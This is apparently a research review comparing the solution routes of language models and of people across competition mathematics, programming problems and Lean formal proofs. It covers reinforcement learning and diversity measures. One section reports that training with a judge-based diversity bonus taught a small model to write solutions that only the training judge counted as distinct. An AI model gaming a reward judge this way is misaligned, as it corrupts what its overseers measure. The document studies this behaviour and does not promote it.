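In algebra, the models and the human solvers found almost the same routes. In combinatorics, the models missed 11 human routes but added 20 of their own, so they seem to know a different set of methods rather than a smaller one. They fell short mainly in geometry, where they missed 15 human routes and added only 7.

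Yang and colleagues also report large gaps in number theory, although the models found about the same share of human routes there as overall. The gap is large because number theory problems have more human routes on average (3.0, compared with 2.3 in combinatorics), and the models added few new ones to make up for those they missed.

*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) suggests a reason for the geometry result. It compared human-written solutions with model-written ones and found that the human solutions used symmetry, angle chasing and auxiliary constructions (extra points or lines added to a figure) more often, while models more often broke problems into explicit symbolic operations. The human and model solutions were much more alike in algebra and number theory. If models tend to calculate, they would be more likely to miss routes that depend on seeing something in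 the figure. However, this comparison is between models and people, and the models could still differ from one another.

### How much the models' routes overlap

Gemini found 150 of the human routes. The other three models added only 25 more, bringing the total to 175, and no model found the remaining 42. To see whether this is a lot of overlap, suppose that all routes were equally hard and that each model missed routes independently of the others. The expected total would be

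$$217\left(1-\frac{87}{217}\cdot\frac{67}{217}\cdot\frac{117}{217}\cdot\frac{89}{217}\right)\approx 211,$$

where each fraction is the share of routes that one model missed. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The models would then have missed about 6 routes between them, instead of 42.

Some routes are harder than others, and that alone could produce the same total, so the models may share blind spots without reasoning alike. Suppose 41 routes are too obscure for any of the models, and each model finds its share of the other 176 independently. The expected total is then 175, the same as observed. Differences between subjects can't explain much of the gap, since repeating the calculation for each subject separately gives about 210. The variation in difficulty would have to be among routes within a subject.

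Yang and colleagues' three runs on 20 problems with 55 human routes provide evidence of such variation. The last column below shows how many routes three runs would find if every route were equally hard for the model and each run found as many as the first.

| Model | First run | After three runs | Expected after three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 39 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28 | 38 | 48 |
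| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 35 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 30 | 46 |

Separate runs of one model don't influence each other, yet every model falls well short of the figure in the last column. Each model finds some routes nearly every time and others hardly ever. A gap like the one between 211 and 175 could therefore arise without any special link between the models, simply because many of the same routes are hard for all of them.

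It is still unclear why the same routes are hard for all the models. Some routes may be hard for anyone, and others only for models that learned from similar material. The total of 175 can't separate these explanations, but data on how often people find each route on their own would help.

Labelling could also account for some of the 42. For example, the labels for the problem about *m*⁴ + 1 overlap, so coders could file a model's binomial solution under Hensel and record the binomial route as missed. The prompt also told models not to list two strategies with the same underlying reasoning, so a model might leave out one of two routes that appear separately on the human list.

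The four models seem to differ more on methods that people haven't posted. On average, 1.8 of them found each of the 50 new routes, compared with 2.9 for each human route that at least one model found.

The data don't show whether someone who already has Gemini's answers would gain much more from other models than from asking Gemini again. Adding the other three models raised coverage of the human routes by 11.5 percentage points on the full set. Two more runs of Gemini raised it by 7.3 points on the 20 problems, but the 95% interval for that gain is wide, from 0 to about 16 points.

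All these coverage figures describe repertoires, not default routes.

### What reinforcement learning does to the number of routes

Training can change how many routes a model uses. In the *Phrasing* study, Lee and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with reinforcement learning. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the training algorithm makes those with correct answers more likely. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on OlympiadBench. They measured variety on their own problem set with Cov@16, the expected number of different routes in 16 correct solutions.

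| Measure | 3B, before | 3B, after | 7B, before | 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 15.2% | 27.8% | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Correct at least once in 32 attempts | 60.3% | 64.4% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Cov@16 | 2.302 | 1.786 | 1.956 | 1.761 |

Both models became much more accurate but used fewer solution routes. The result for the 3B model looks reliable. Cov@16 averaged 1.71 across three training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, Cov@16 fell from 2.13 to 1.79. In a run of 200 steps instead of 100, it fell to 1.45.

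Cov@16 doesn't show how strongly a model favours its main route. A value of 1.786 could mean that the model has two routes on every problem and takes the second about 9% of the time, or that it uses two routes equally often on 79% of problems and only one on the rest. Two traces on the same problem would take the same route with probability 0.83 in the first case and, on average, 0.61 in the second.

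A narrower range of solutions within each model does not mean that different models converge. Suppose two models both split their solutions 60–40 between two routes, so they choose the same route 52% of the time. If training moves both to a 90–10 split, that figure rises to 82% if they favour the same route and falls to 18% if they favour different ones. Lee and colleagues measured variety within each model and did not report whether their trained models settled on the same routes.

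They also tried training methods designed to preserve variety. One rewards solutions whose embeddings differ, and two versions of another reward differences in wording or in equations. Over three seeds on the 3B model, these methods gave average Cov@16 values between 1.61 and 1.75, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. With the reward for varied wording, the wording became more varied between steps 25 and 100, but 80.6% of that increase came from solutions that used the same approach and differed more in their text. Text metrics are therefore weak as training rewards for route variety, as they are as measures of it, because a model can earn the reward by rewriting one argument in several ways.

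### Rewarding new routes through a judge

The obvious remedy is to reward different routes directly. Lee and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3.5-35B, group the correct solutions to each problem during training. In one version of the reward, each solution in a group of *n* received a bonus of 1/√*n*, so the whole group received

$$n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\sqrt n.$$

Eight correct solutions get a total bonus of 2.83 if the judge puts them all in one group, 4 if it splits them into two groups of four, and 8 if it puts each in its own group. The model therefore gets a larger bonus whenever the judge splits its solutions into more groups, whether or not the routes really differ.

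GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, also judged the results. The ranges below cover three versions of the reward on the 3B model.

| Training | Cov@16, judged by GPT-5.2 | Cov@16, judged by the training judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correctness reward only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| With the judge's diversity bonus | 1.43–1.50 | 1.66–1.79 |

By GPT-5.2's count, training with the bonus produced less varied solutions than training on correctness alone, while the training judge's counts showed little difference. GPT-5.2 counted more routes than the training judge before training, but fewer after training with the bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the training judge counts as different.

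This is a plausible reading, though the bonus didn't work very well even by the training judge's count, which never returned to the untrained model's 2.03. The result also comes from a single small model. The paper gives Claude's counts for the earlier training methods but not for the models trained with this bonus, so the finding that the bonus made things worse depends on GPT-5.2. The judge-trained models are about two to three standard deviations below the average for ordinary reinforcement learning, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

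### The claim that arithmetic leaves few methods

Usama and Chang suggested, after seeing their results, that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, which would be a different reason for models to reason alike. If mathematics in general had few correct methods, there would be little point in looking for variety.

The evidence is the similarity of models' activations on easy GSM8K problems, recorded at the last token of the problem, before the model had written any of its solution. A model may already have started to settle on a method by then, but a similarity score can't show which one. The solutions were not sorted by route.

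The claim may be right about operations such as carrying, borrowing and multiplication. But solvers can also set up a word problem differently, choosing different quantities to calculate even if they multiply in the same way. Only a tiny share of GSM8K problems passed Lee and colleagues' filter, which is partly consistent with the claim. However, the filter removed problems with short solutions and would also reject a problem with exactly two approaches.

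Usama and Chang also describe mathematical reasoning as a whole as algorithmically constrained. This is much harder to defend, because 67 of Yang and colleagues' 80 contest problems have at least two human solution routes. It is also hard to explain this way why Qwen2.5-3B used fewer routes after reinforcement learning on the same problems, since the number of correct methods had not changed.

A direct test would compare models' activations on problems with one workable route and on equally difficult problems with several. If Usama and Chang are right, successful models should have more similar activations on the problems with one route.

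### Comparing defaults directly

The closest existing comparison of defaults uses puzzles with several correct *answers*. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) gave each model each puzzle 32 times and called the model's most frequent valid solution its default. It used a symbolic task and ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles about matching people or objects with their attributes. On symbolic problems with two valid solutions, the default made up 78 to 88% of a model's valid outputs. With six, it still made up 58 to 72%.

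Pairs of the three main models shared a default on 63 to 81% of the symbolic problems and 66 to 77% of the ZebraLogic puzzles. This is good evidence that different models can have the same default when nothing in the task favours one answer. It is less clear that the result applies to solution routes. Renaming the values in a puzzle often moved both models in a pair to the same new default, which suggests that they were trying options in a similar order. A choice between matching and casework doesn't come with a similar list of labelled options.

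Sharing a default also doesn't guarantee frequent agreement. For example, two models might each give their default solution 80% of the time on problems with two solutions, and share a default on 70% of those problems. One response from each would then match 68% of the time where the defaults are the same and 32% where they differ. The average is 57%, not far above the 50% expected if both models chose at random.

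No published study appears to have compared the routes that frontier models take on competition mathematics by sampling several models repeatedly with a plain prompt. A first estimate would need little new data. In their plain prompt, Yang and colleagues asked for a method summary and key steps along with the answer, so coders could sort the resulting 320 solutions, one per model for each problem, by route. One solution can't show which route a model usually takes on a particular problem, but the full set is enough to estimate how often two models take the same route on average. With 80 problems, the standard error for each pair of models would be at most 5.6 percentage points.

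## Programming problems solvable by different algorithms

A program gives researchers more evidence about its method than a written solution does. Unlike a reasoning trace, it has to contain every step of its algorithm. Researchers can analyse the code's structure, measure how its running time grows with input size, and record its intermediate states. They can also check that it works by running it on test inputs, without having to judge an argument.

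Take the maximum subarray problem, which asks for the largest sum of a run of consecutive numbers in a list. For the list −2, 1, −3, 4, −1, 2, 1, −5, 4 the answer is 6, from the run 4, −1, 2, 1. One algorithm is exhaustive search. It takes each starting point in turn, extends the run to the right one number at a time, and remembers the largest sum. Another algorithm goes through the list only once. At the *j*-th number, *xⱼ*, it calculates the largest sum *bⱼ* of any run that ends there. Such a run either continues the best run that ended one place earlier or starts afresh, so

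$$b_j=\max(b_{j-1}+x_j,\;x_j),$$

and the largest *bⱼ* is the answer.

For a list of *n* numbers, exhaustive search calculates *n*(*n* + 1)/2 sums, while the single pass makes *n* updates. That is 45 sums against 9 updates for nine numbers, and about 5 billion against 100,000 for 100,000 numbers. Both programs pass tests with short lists, but a long list and a tight time limit would rule out exhaustive search. The choice of tests therefore affects how many solution routes a problem has.

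Two programs can also look quite different and share an algorithm. One might calculate *bⱼ* in a loop, and another with a function that calls itself on a shorter list. A third might keep a running total *Pⱼ* of the whole list, along with the smallest earlier total *mⱼ* (starting from 0), and calculate *Pⱼ* − *mⱼ*. This program subtracts a minimum where the others take a maximum, but

$$P_j-m_j=P_j-\min(m_{j-1},P_{j-1})=\max(b_{j-1}+x_j,\;x_j)=b_j.$$

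All three produce the values −2, 1, −2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 1, 5. A textbook might still present the third as a separate method, so here too researchers need a rule for whether a reformulation counts as a different method.

### Comparing programs as they run

*Dynamic Neural Program Embedding for Program Repair* (2017) uses bubble sort and insertion sort to show why it helps to record a program's states. The two algorithms have very similar code, but their states soon differ. After one pass over the list 8, 5, 1, 4, 3, insertion sort has 5, 8, 1, 4, 3 and bubble sort has 5, 1, 4, 3, 8.

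Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, turn this idea into a similarity score called BehaveSim. They record the sequence of partial or provisional solutions that each program produces, and define a distance *d* between any two of them, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A method called dynamic time warping then lines up the two sequences, letting one entry match several neighbouring entries if one program moves more slowly than the other. If *π* is such an alignment of sequences *X* and *Y*, the similarity is

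$$1-\frac{\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}d(x_i,y_j)}{\min(|X|,|Y|)}.$$

BehaveSim averages this value over many inputs and starting points. Zhang and Lu compared it with other measures on 30 pairs of programs. One of the other measures, CodeBLEU, combines overlap in wording with overlap in code structure.

| Type of pair | Example | CodeBLEU | BehaveSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar code, same results, different steps | Matrix multiplication with the loops in a different order | 0.97 | 0.56 |
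| Similar code, different results and steps | Always visiting the nearest city, or always the farthest | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Different code, same results and steps | Recursive and iterative bubble sort | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Different code and steps, same results | Quicksort and bubble sort | 0.75 | 0.46 |

These averages favour BehaveSim, but the individual scores are harder to use for grouping programs by route. The two matrix programs score only 0.32, although most programmers would say they use the same algorithm. A threshold low enough to group them together would also group 13 of the 14 pairs of different sorting algorithms, two of which score 0.78 and 0.79.

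The maximum subarray problem shows another difficulty. If researchers record the best sum found so far, exhaustive search gives 2, 4, 4, 6 after its first four starting points and stays at 6, while the single pass gives −2, 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 6. But if exhaustive search goes through the *end* points instead and extends each run to the left, its best sums after each end point match those of the single pass. BehaveSim would then give a similarity of 1 to two programs even though, for a long list, one needs 5 billion sums and the other 100,000 updates. It would also score the two versions of exhaustive search as different. Zhang and Lu leave running time and memory use for future work, so anyone using their score to identify routes should measure these as well.

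Running a program can also show that it doesn't do what its code suggests. Zhang and Lu describe two model-written programs for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. One was supposed to consider how promising each city was for later steps, but a bug set those values to zero. The other weighted distance so heavily that no other factor affected its choices. Both programs therefore always went to the nearest unvisited city, although someone who classified them only by reading the code might have recorded two strategies.

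Zhang and Lu's method requires programs that build or improve a solution step by step. Many contest programs apply a formula or print a single number, so they may produce no useful sequence of partial solutions to compare.

### Finding problems with two algorithms

Jangra and Muresan wanted to cover a wider range of problems, so they compared the code itself. Their dataset, DivAlgo, starts from the 11,690 problems and 4.36 million correct human submissions in CodeContests+. They kept only the 1.73 million C++ programs, because differences between programming languages could distort the comparison. They also dropped 1,326 problems with fewer than 20 correct C++ programs, 205 with no problem statement and 966 duplicates. This left 9,193 problems, averaging 176 correct programs each.

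A typical problem has about 15,400 pairs of programs, too many for a language model to compare on every problem. Jangra and Muresan therefore shortlisted programs using two measures that need less computation. One uses program dependence graphs, which record which statements depend on values or conditions set by others. The other uses an embedding model called CodeXEmbed. For each measure, they started with a typical program and repeatedly added the one farthest from those already chosen. They took ten programs using the graphs, six using the embeddings and five at random, which left a median of 19 after removing duplicates.

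Next they took the three least similar pairs that had no program in common. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the algorithms in each pair differed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke ties. The final dataset has 7,623 problems, each with two representative human solutions and a larger pool of human programs. Presumably the judges found no suitable pair for most of the other 1,570.

Jangra and Muresan tested how well each method ranked 100 random pairs by similarity, using the majority judgment of several language models as the standard. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Individual language models scored about 0.85, CodeXEmbed 0.709 and the graphs 0.657. The graphs supplied almost half of the shortlist but were a weak measure of similarity, scoring only 0.577 on a later set of 700 pairs.

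Jangra and Muresan also had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label every representative solution at three levels, using 13 paradigms (such as greedy algorithms or dynamic programming), 64 techniques (such as prefix sums) and 22 data structures. These labels have the same meaning across the dataset, unlike route labels written for one problem.

| Difference between the two solutions | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
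| Different paradigms | 3,276 | 43% |
| Same paradigm, different techniques | 2,000 | 26% |
| Same paradigm and technique, different data structures | 1,672 | 22% |
| No difference in labels | 675 | 9% |

A researcher who counts only a change of paradigm as a new route would therefore keep fewer than half of the problems. The last row also shows that the judges can disagree with the labels. Some disagreement is hard to avoid because the categories overlap. For example, people describe the single-pass algorithm for maximum subarray as both dynamic programming and a greedy algorithm.

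The quality of the tests also matters, because a test that breaks its problem's rules can reject a correct program, and too few tests can let a wrong or slow one through. *CodeContests+* (2025) replaced the tests in an older dataset, CodeContests, after finding that only 67.1% of that dataset's 1.18 million generated tests obeyed the rules of their problems. Jangra and Muresan used 15 tests per problem, compared with an average of 25 in the smallest prepared version of CodeContests+.

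### How varied the models' programs are

Given an ordinary prompt, 24 models each wrote 50 programs for each of 1,000 test problems. To measure how varied the programs were, Jangra and Muresan retrained CodeXEmbed on 14,195 pairs that language models had judged, then used its similarities to compute the Vendi score, an effective number of dissimilar programs. Human solutions scored 14.27 on average. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, and the least varied, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, scored 2.43.

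Jangra and Muresan state that the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reaches about 31% of human diversity, although its score of 4.84 is 34% of the human score of 14.27. The percentages differ because larger pools of programs tend to get higher scores, and Gemini had about 43 correct programs per problem while the human pools had about 27. Comparing random subsets of equal size gives 4.18 for Gemini and 13.29 for people, which is 31%.

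| Model | Attempts passed | Programs compared per problem | Model score | Human score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.9% | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.6% | 21.9 | 4.32 | 11.29 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7% | 11.5 | 3.54 | 5.20 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9% | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

The ratio is a poor way to rank models, since a model that almost never solves a problem gets the highest figure here. Pools of about eight programs limit how high even the human score can rise, and the figures for Qwen2.5-0.5B cover only the 49 problems it solved at least twice. The 31% is the ratio for a capable model on pools of about 25 programs, not the highest ratio any model reached.

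The comparison also sets one model against many people. One person asked to write 50 programs would probably repeat a few favourite methods too. The combined output of all 24 models is a better match for the human pool. At matched sample sizes, it scored 6.69, which is above the best single model's 4.32 but only about half the human score.

Asking one model for variety worked better than pooling. The iterative method, which involves showing the model its earlier programs and asking for a fundamentally different algorithm, raised Gemma-4-31B's matched score from 4.14 to 8.83. Asking for five solutions in a single response gave 7.45, while raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2 gave only 4.58. Combining varied output from three models gave 9.53, not much more than Gemma achieved alone.

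On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs from both Gemma and people, the iterative method reached 70.5% of the human score. It reached 66% across all problems where at least two of Gemma's attempts were correct. Either way, Gemma can write a much wider range of programs than it normally does. The pooled score of 6.69, by contrast, reflects what the models write by default.

Some of the gain from pooling may come from style, which the retrained embedding doesn't completely ignore. Still measured against language models' judgements, the embedding's ranking of pairs scored 0.727, up from 0.686 before retraining. On Zhang and Lu's programs, it gave an average similarity of 0.87 to pairs with the same algorithm in different code and 0.65 to pairs with different algorithms. BehaveSim separated the two groups more clearly, with averages of 1.00 and 0.46.

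### Popular algorithms and requested algorithms

To see which algorithm a model preferred, Jangra and Muresan measured how close its ordinary solutions were to each of the two human references. They measured the other human solutions the same way to see which algorithm was more popular with people. The correlation between models' preferences and human popularity averaged 0.695. They conclude that different models share preferences that pooling can't remove.

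The correlation suggests that people's and models' preferences shift in the same direction across problems, but it doesn't show how strongly the models converge. Suppose people choose algorithm A 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on three problems. The correlation is 1 whether models choose it 10%, 50% and 90% of the time or 49%, 50% and 51%. On the third problem, two independent model-written programs would use the same algorithm with probability 0.82 in the first case and 0.50 in the second, compared with 0.68 for two people. Jangra and Muresan don't report the probability that two models choose the same route, but researchers could calculate it by labelling the ordinary solutions.

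Jangra and Muresan then tested whether models could switch to the algorithm they normally use less often. They identified each model's default paradigm from half of its ordinary solutions, then wrote prompts that named the paradigm, technique and data structures of one reference solution. When the prompt named the default paradigm, the share of programs using it rose only from 91.5% to 93.8%. When the prompt named the other paradigm, the share using that one rose from 15.4% to 34.7%.

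The larger increase shows that these models can produce approaches other than the default. But about two-thirds of the programs still didn't use the requested paradigm. A model might be unable to write that kind of algorithm, or it might ignore an instruction that seems unsuitable for the problem. The classifier might also mislabel programs that do use the requested paradigm.

Another test checked whether ten programs included at least one match for each of the two reference solutions. The table shows how often Gemma-4-31B's programs did.

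| References differ in | Ordinary prompt | Iterative method | Prompt names the approaches | Human programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | 28.2% | 60.8% | 46.6% | 70.0% |
| Technique | 21.8% | 37.9% | 40.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure | 10.0% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 79.6% |

Jangra and Muresan take these results as evidence that the strategies are latent in the models rather than absent. The first row fits this interpretation best, since Gemma found both paradigms more often by avoiding its earlier solutions than by following explicit labels. With only two references, neither humans nor models get credit for a valid third approach. This may explain some of the misses in the human column, where ten other human programs missed at least one of the two paradigms on 30% of the problems.

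### Counting algorithms with a judge

In an earlier study, *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025) counted groups of programs instead of measuring the programs' similarity. They used APPS, a collection of programming problems with human solutions, and had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, explain what two programs did and then classify their algorithms as the same or different. They grouped the programs by algorithm and calculated the effective number of algorithms from the entropy of the groups.

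Human solutions contained 2.1 to 2.8 effective algorithms, depending on the source and difficulty of the problems, while GPT-4o's correct solutions contained 1.1 to 1.4. This study also found people more varied, but the human figure is far below DivAlgo's Vendi score of 14.27. DivAlgo uses a different dataset and deliberately selects problems with dissimilar solutions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Vendi score also rises with partial differences between programs, so 14.27 doesn't mean that people used about 14 algorithms per problem.

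The benefit of pooling models depended on the problems. Lee, Chon and colleagues combined solutions from Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o to introductory problems. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the effective number rose by 0.20 over the best single model, to 1.92. On problems from AtCoder, another contest site, it rose by only 0.02, to 1.56. Many of the easier problems may have one obvious algorithm. When the researchers inspected human solutions to introductory problems, they found that most used the same algorithm.

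The judge wasn't always consistent. One problem asks how many three-digit passwords are possible when each digit runs from 1 to *N*. A program can print *N*³ or list every password and count them. The judge correctly separated the formula from one program that listed the passwords, but grouped it with another that listed them using a library function. It explained that both programs counted the possible combinations, which describes the task rather than the method.

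People had trouble with longer programs too. When Lee, Chon and colleagues asked them whether they accepted the judge's decisions, acceptance fell from 91% to 72% as the difference in text between the two programs grew. Cohen's kappa between the human annotators was 0.58 for pairs with moderate differences and 0.25 for pairs with the largest. Jangra and Muresan cite this as a reason for using language models to build DivAlgo, where two C++ programs for a problem differ by at least 1,800 character edits on average. But if people can't agree on long programs, there is no firm standard for checking the models' judgements.

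### What the human baseline includes

A wider range of algorithms isn't always better. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that models used a narrower range than people, but the models' programs were more often correct and efficient. A model that always solves the maximum subarray problem in a single pass shows less variety than people who sometimes submit exhaustive search, but its algorithm is faster. Part of the gap in DivAlgo could come from slower human algorithms that still pass the tests. Comparing only programs with similar running times would show how much variety remains among good solutions.

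Selecting dissimilar programs may also have inflated DivAlgo's human score. Jangra and Muresan don't clearly explain how they reduced an average of 176 available programs per problem to pools of about 27.

The selection of models also limits the results. Twenty-two of the 24 are open models, mostly small ones, and the other two are Google's lighter Flash models. Sixteen succeeded in fewer than 20% of their attempts, so their scores come mainly from the problems that were easiest for them. Larger frontier models might have different defaults or follow requests for another algorithm more reliably.

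Human programs may also become less useful as an independent baseline. In an experiment in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), people's solutions to algorithmic tasks were 44.9% closer together when they had help from a language model. Researchers who read the solutions counted six distinct ideas in those written with help and nine in those written without it. The effect didn't appear on open-ended design tasks. Recent submissions to contest sites may already include programs written with a model's help, so a new human baseline should record whether each author used one.

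## Formal proofs compared by the lemmas and tactics they use

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical arguments. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, and it records every result the proof relies on. Researchers can therefore compare formal proofs without checking their validity themselves, but they still have to decide whether two valid proofs make the same argument.

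### What Lean checks

Most of the studies below use the proof assistant Lean and its main library, Mathlib. People and models usually write Lean proofs with tactics, commands that build a proof step by step. *Construction-Verification* (2026) lists some common ones: `rw` replaces a term using an equation, `simp` simplifies an expression using a database of rules, and `linarith` solves linear inequalities. Lean turns the tactics into a single expression, the proof term, and a small trusted part of Lean called the kernel checks only this term.

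Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, gives a short example: if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c* + 1. His proof first gets *a* ≤ *c* by transitivity, then adds 1 on the right. With *h1* and *h2* as names for the two assumptions, the proof term is essentially

`le_succ_of_le (le_trans h1 h2)`

Another proof could add 1 first, to get *b* ≤ *c* + 1, and then use transitivity:

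`le_trans h1 (le_succ_of_le h2)`

Both proofs use the same two lemmas, which are proved results that other proofs can cite. A third proof could consist of the single command `linarith`, which would find the steps automatically.

A proof's dependency closure is everything it relies on, directly or through other lemmas and definitions. The first two proofs above have the same closure, because a closure doesn't record the order in which a proof uses its lemmas.

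Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. This suits a library, because someone who uses a theorem needs to know only that it is true, but it means the rule cannot distinguish one solution route from another. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) had Lean's kernel compare 70 pairs of proofs, each pair proving the same theorem, and the kernel classed the two proofs as equal in every pair.

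### Five proofs that there are infinitely many primes

Nikolaou measured how much proofs differ from one another. He began with his own small proof checker and five proofs that no finite set contains every prime.

Euclid's proof uses *q*, the smallest prime factor of 1 plus the product of all the primes in *S*. If *S* contains every prime, it contains *q*, so *q* divides the product. But *q* also divides the product plus 1, and no prime divides two consecutive numbers.

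**Euclid with a lemma.** The same construction first proves that every finite set of primes misses one. The theorem then follows from this lemma.

The version of Euclid's proof with finer steps also shows why *q* divides the product, by writing the product as *q* times the product of the other primes.

**Goldbach.** The Fermat numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, given by

$$F_i=2^{2^i}+1,$$

have no prime factors in common. If *S* has *k* primes, take the smallest prime factor of each of the first *k* + 1 Fermat numbers. All of these factors belong to *S*, so two of them must be equal, which is impossible.

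In Furstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes, a set of integers is open if each of its members lies in an arithmetic progression, infinite in both directions, that stays inside the set. A set is closed if its complement is open. Every nonempty open set is therefore infinite. The multiples of any prime form a closed set, and so does a finite union of such sets. If a finite set *S* contained every prime, the multiples of its members would together form a closed set consisting of every integer except 1 and −1. Then {1, −1} would be open, which is impossible because it is finite and nonempty.

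Nikolaou decided in advance that the three versions of Euclid's proof are the same argument, that Goldbach's is similar and that Furstenberg's is very different. He then tested 19 measures to see which ones ranked the proofs' similarity in that order. Four of them are especially useful for comparing routes.

Tree edit distance treats a proof term as a tree. It counts the fewest nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn tree *A* into tree *B*. Nikolaou divides this by the total number of nodes, so the similarity is

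$$1-\frac{\text{TED}(A,B)}{|A|+|B|}.$$

Two trees with the same shape but no labels in common would score 0.5, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean half the argument is the same.

Normal-form distance makes the same comparison after normalisation, which unfolds abbreviations and removes detours.

Dependency Jaccard similarity compares the closures *D* of the two proofs:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|D_A\cap D_B|}{|D_A\cup D_B|}.$$

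The corresponding distance is 1 − *J*.

Dependency graph edit distance also takes account of which result depends on which. With *V* for the results in a closure, *L* for the links between them and △ for the items that belong to only one of two sets, it is

$$\frac{|V_A\triangle V_B|+|L_A\triangle L_B|}{|V_A|+|V_B|+|L_A|+|L_B|}.$$

The table gives each proof's similarity to Euclid's. The last row shows the share of test sets on which the two proofs produce the same new prime.

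| Measure | Euclid with a lemma | Euclid in finer steps | Goldbach | Furstenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree edit, raw proof | 0.512 | 0.756 | 0.500 | 0.514 |
| Tree edit, normal form | 1.000 | 0.779 | 0.512 | 0.552 |
| Dependency Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.429 | 0.333 |
| Dependency graph edit | 1.000 | 0.839 | 0.500 | 0.405 |
| Same new prime | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

Edit distances between the raw trees barely distinguish a variant of Euclid's proof from a different proof. The published sizes and scores imply that turning Euclid's proof into the version with a lemma takes 82 edits, compared with 83 for Goldbach's proof and 85 for Furstenberg's. Normalising the trees makes the two versions of Euclid's proof identical, but it puts Furstenberg's proof closer to Euclid's than Goldbach's is.

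Both dependency measures give the intended order, but the Jaccard scores are weaker evidence than they look. Euclid's closure has 13 items, Goldbach's 17 and Furstenberg's 23. The scores of 0.429 and 0.333 are 9/21 and 9/27, so Goldbach's and Furstenberg's proofs each share nine items with Euclid's. Furstenberg's scores lower only because it needs more results, and a long proof by a closely related method would score lower for the same reason. Nikolaou also wrote the checker's lemma library and declared the dependencies by hand, so the scores partly depend on how he divided up the mathematics.

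### The prime that Furstenberg's proof produces

The last row of the table comes from running the proofs as programs. Given a finite set of primes, each proof can produce a prime that is not in the set. Nikolaou ran them on all 1,024 subsets of the first ten primes.

For {2, 3, 5, 7}, Euclid's proof calculates 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211, which is prime. Goldbach's proof skips 3 and 5 because they are already in the set, and returns 17. Furstenberg's proof also returns 211, and it gives the same result as Euclid's on every other subset.

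The topology makes it hard to see that Furstenberg's proof uses Euclid's argument. If {1, −1} were open, it would contain a whole arithmetic progression through 1. In the proof, the step of this progression is the product of the primes in *S*, so the next number after 1 is that product plus 1. This number has a prime factor, which would have to be in *S*, and Euclid's contradiction follows. Nikolaou notes that I. D. Mercer had already shown by hand, in 2009, that the two proofs share this underlying argument.

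However, the match depends on which number is taken from the progression. As Furstenberg wrote it, the proof needs only some number above 1, though the first is the natural choice. When Nikolaou took the second such number instead, the proof used twice the product plus 1. For {2, 3} it then returned 13 instead of 7, and agreement with Euclid's proof fell from 100% of the test sets to none.

If the step that gives an argument its form identifies the route, Furstenberg's proof has its own route, because a reader can follow it without thinking of the product plus 1. Comparing the primes shows what the two proofs construct, which is worth recording separately. Both proofs give the same bound on the next prime, which would matter to someone who wanted to know how large that prime could be.

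### The same test in Lean

Nikolaou repeated the comparison in Lean with 19 proofs of three theorems: the infinitude of the primes, the irrationality of √2 and the formula for the sum of the first *n* whole numbers. He used 18 measures and took the dependencies automatically from Mathlib. Five measures, including normal-form distance and both dependency measures, gave the intended order on all three theorems. The average dependency Jaccard similarity was 1.00 for rewritten proofs, 0.66 for similar ones and 0.45 for different ones.

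These are averages over all the proofs in each category, and the scores for individual proofs are less consistent. The table shows similarity to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. "Direct lemmas" is the Jaccard similarity of the sets of Mathlib theorems that each proof uses directly.

| Proof | Intended relation to Euclid's | Direct lemmas | Dependency Jaccard | Normal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
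| Euclid with a lemma | Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Euclid in finer steps | Same | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Citing Mathlib's theorem | Similar | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Goldbach | Similar | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Furstenberg | Different | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Citing a result on sums of 1/*p* | Different | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

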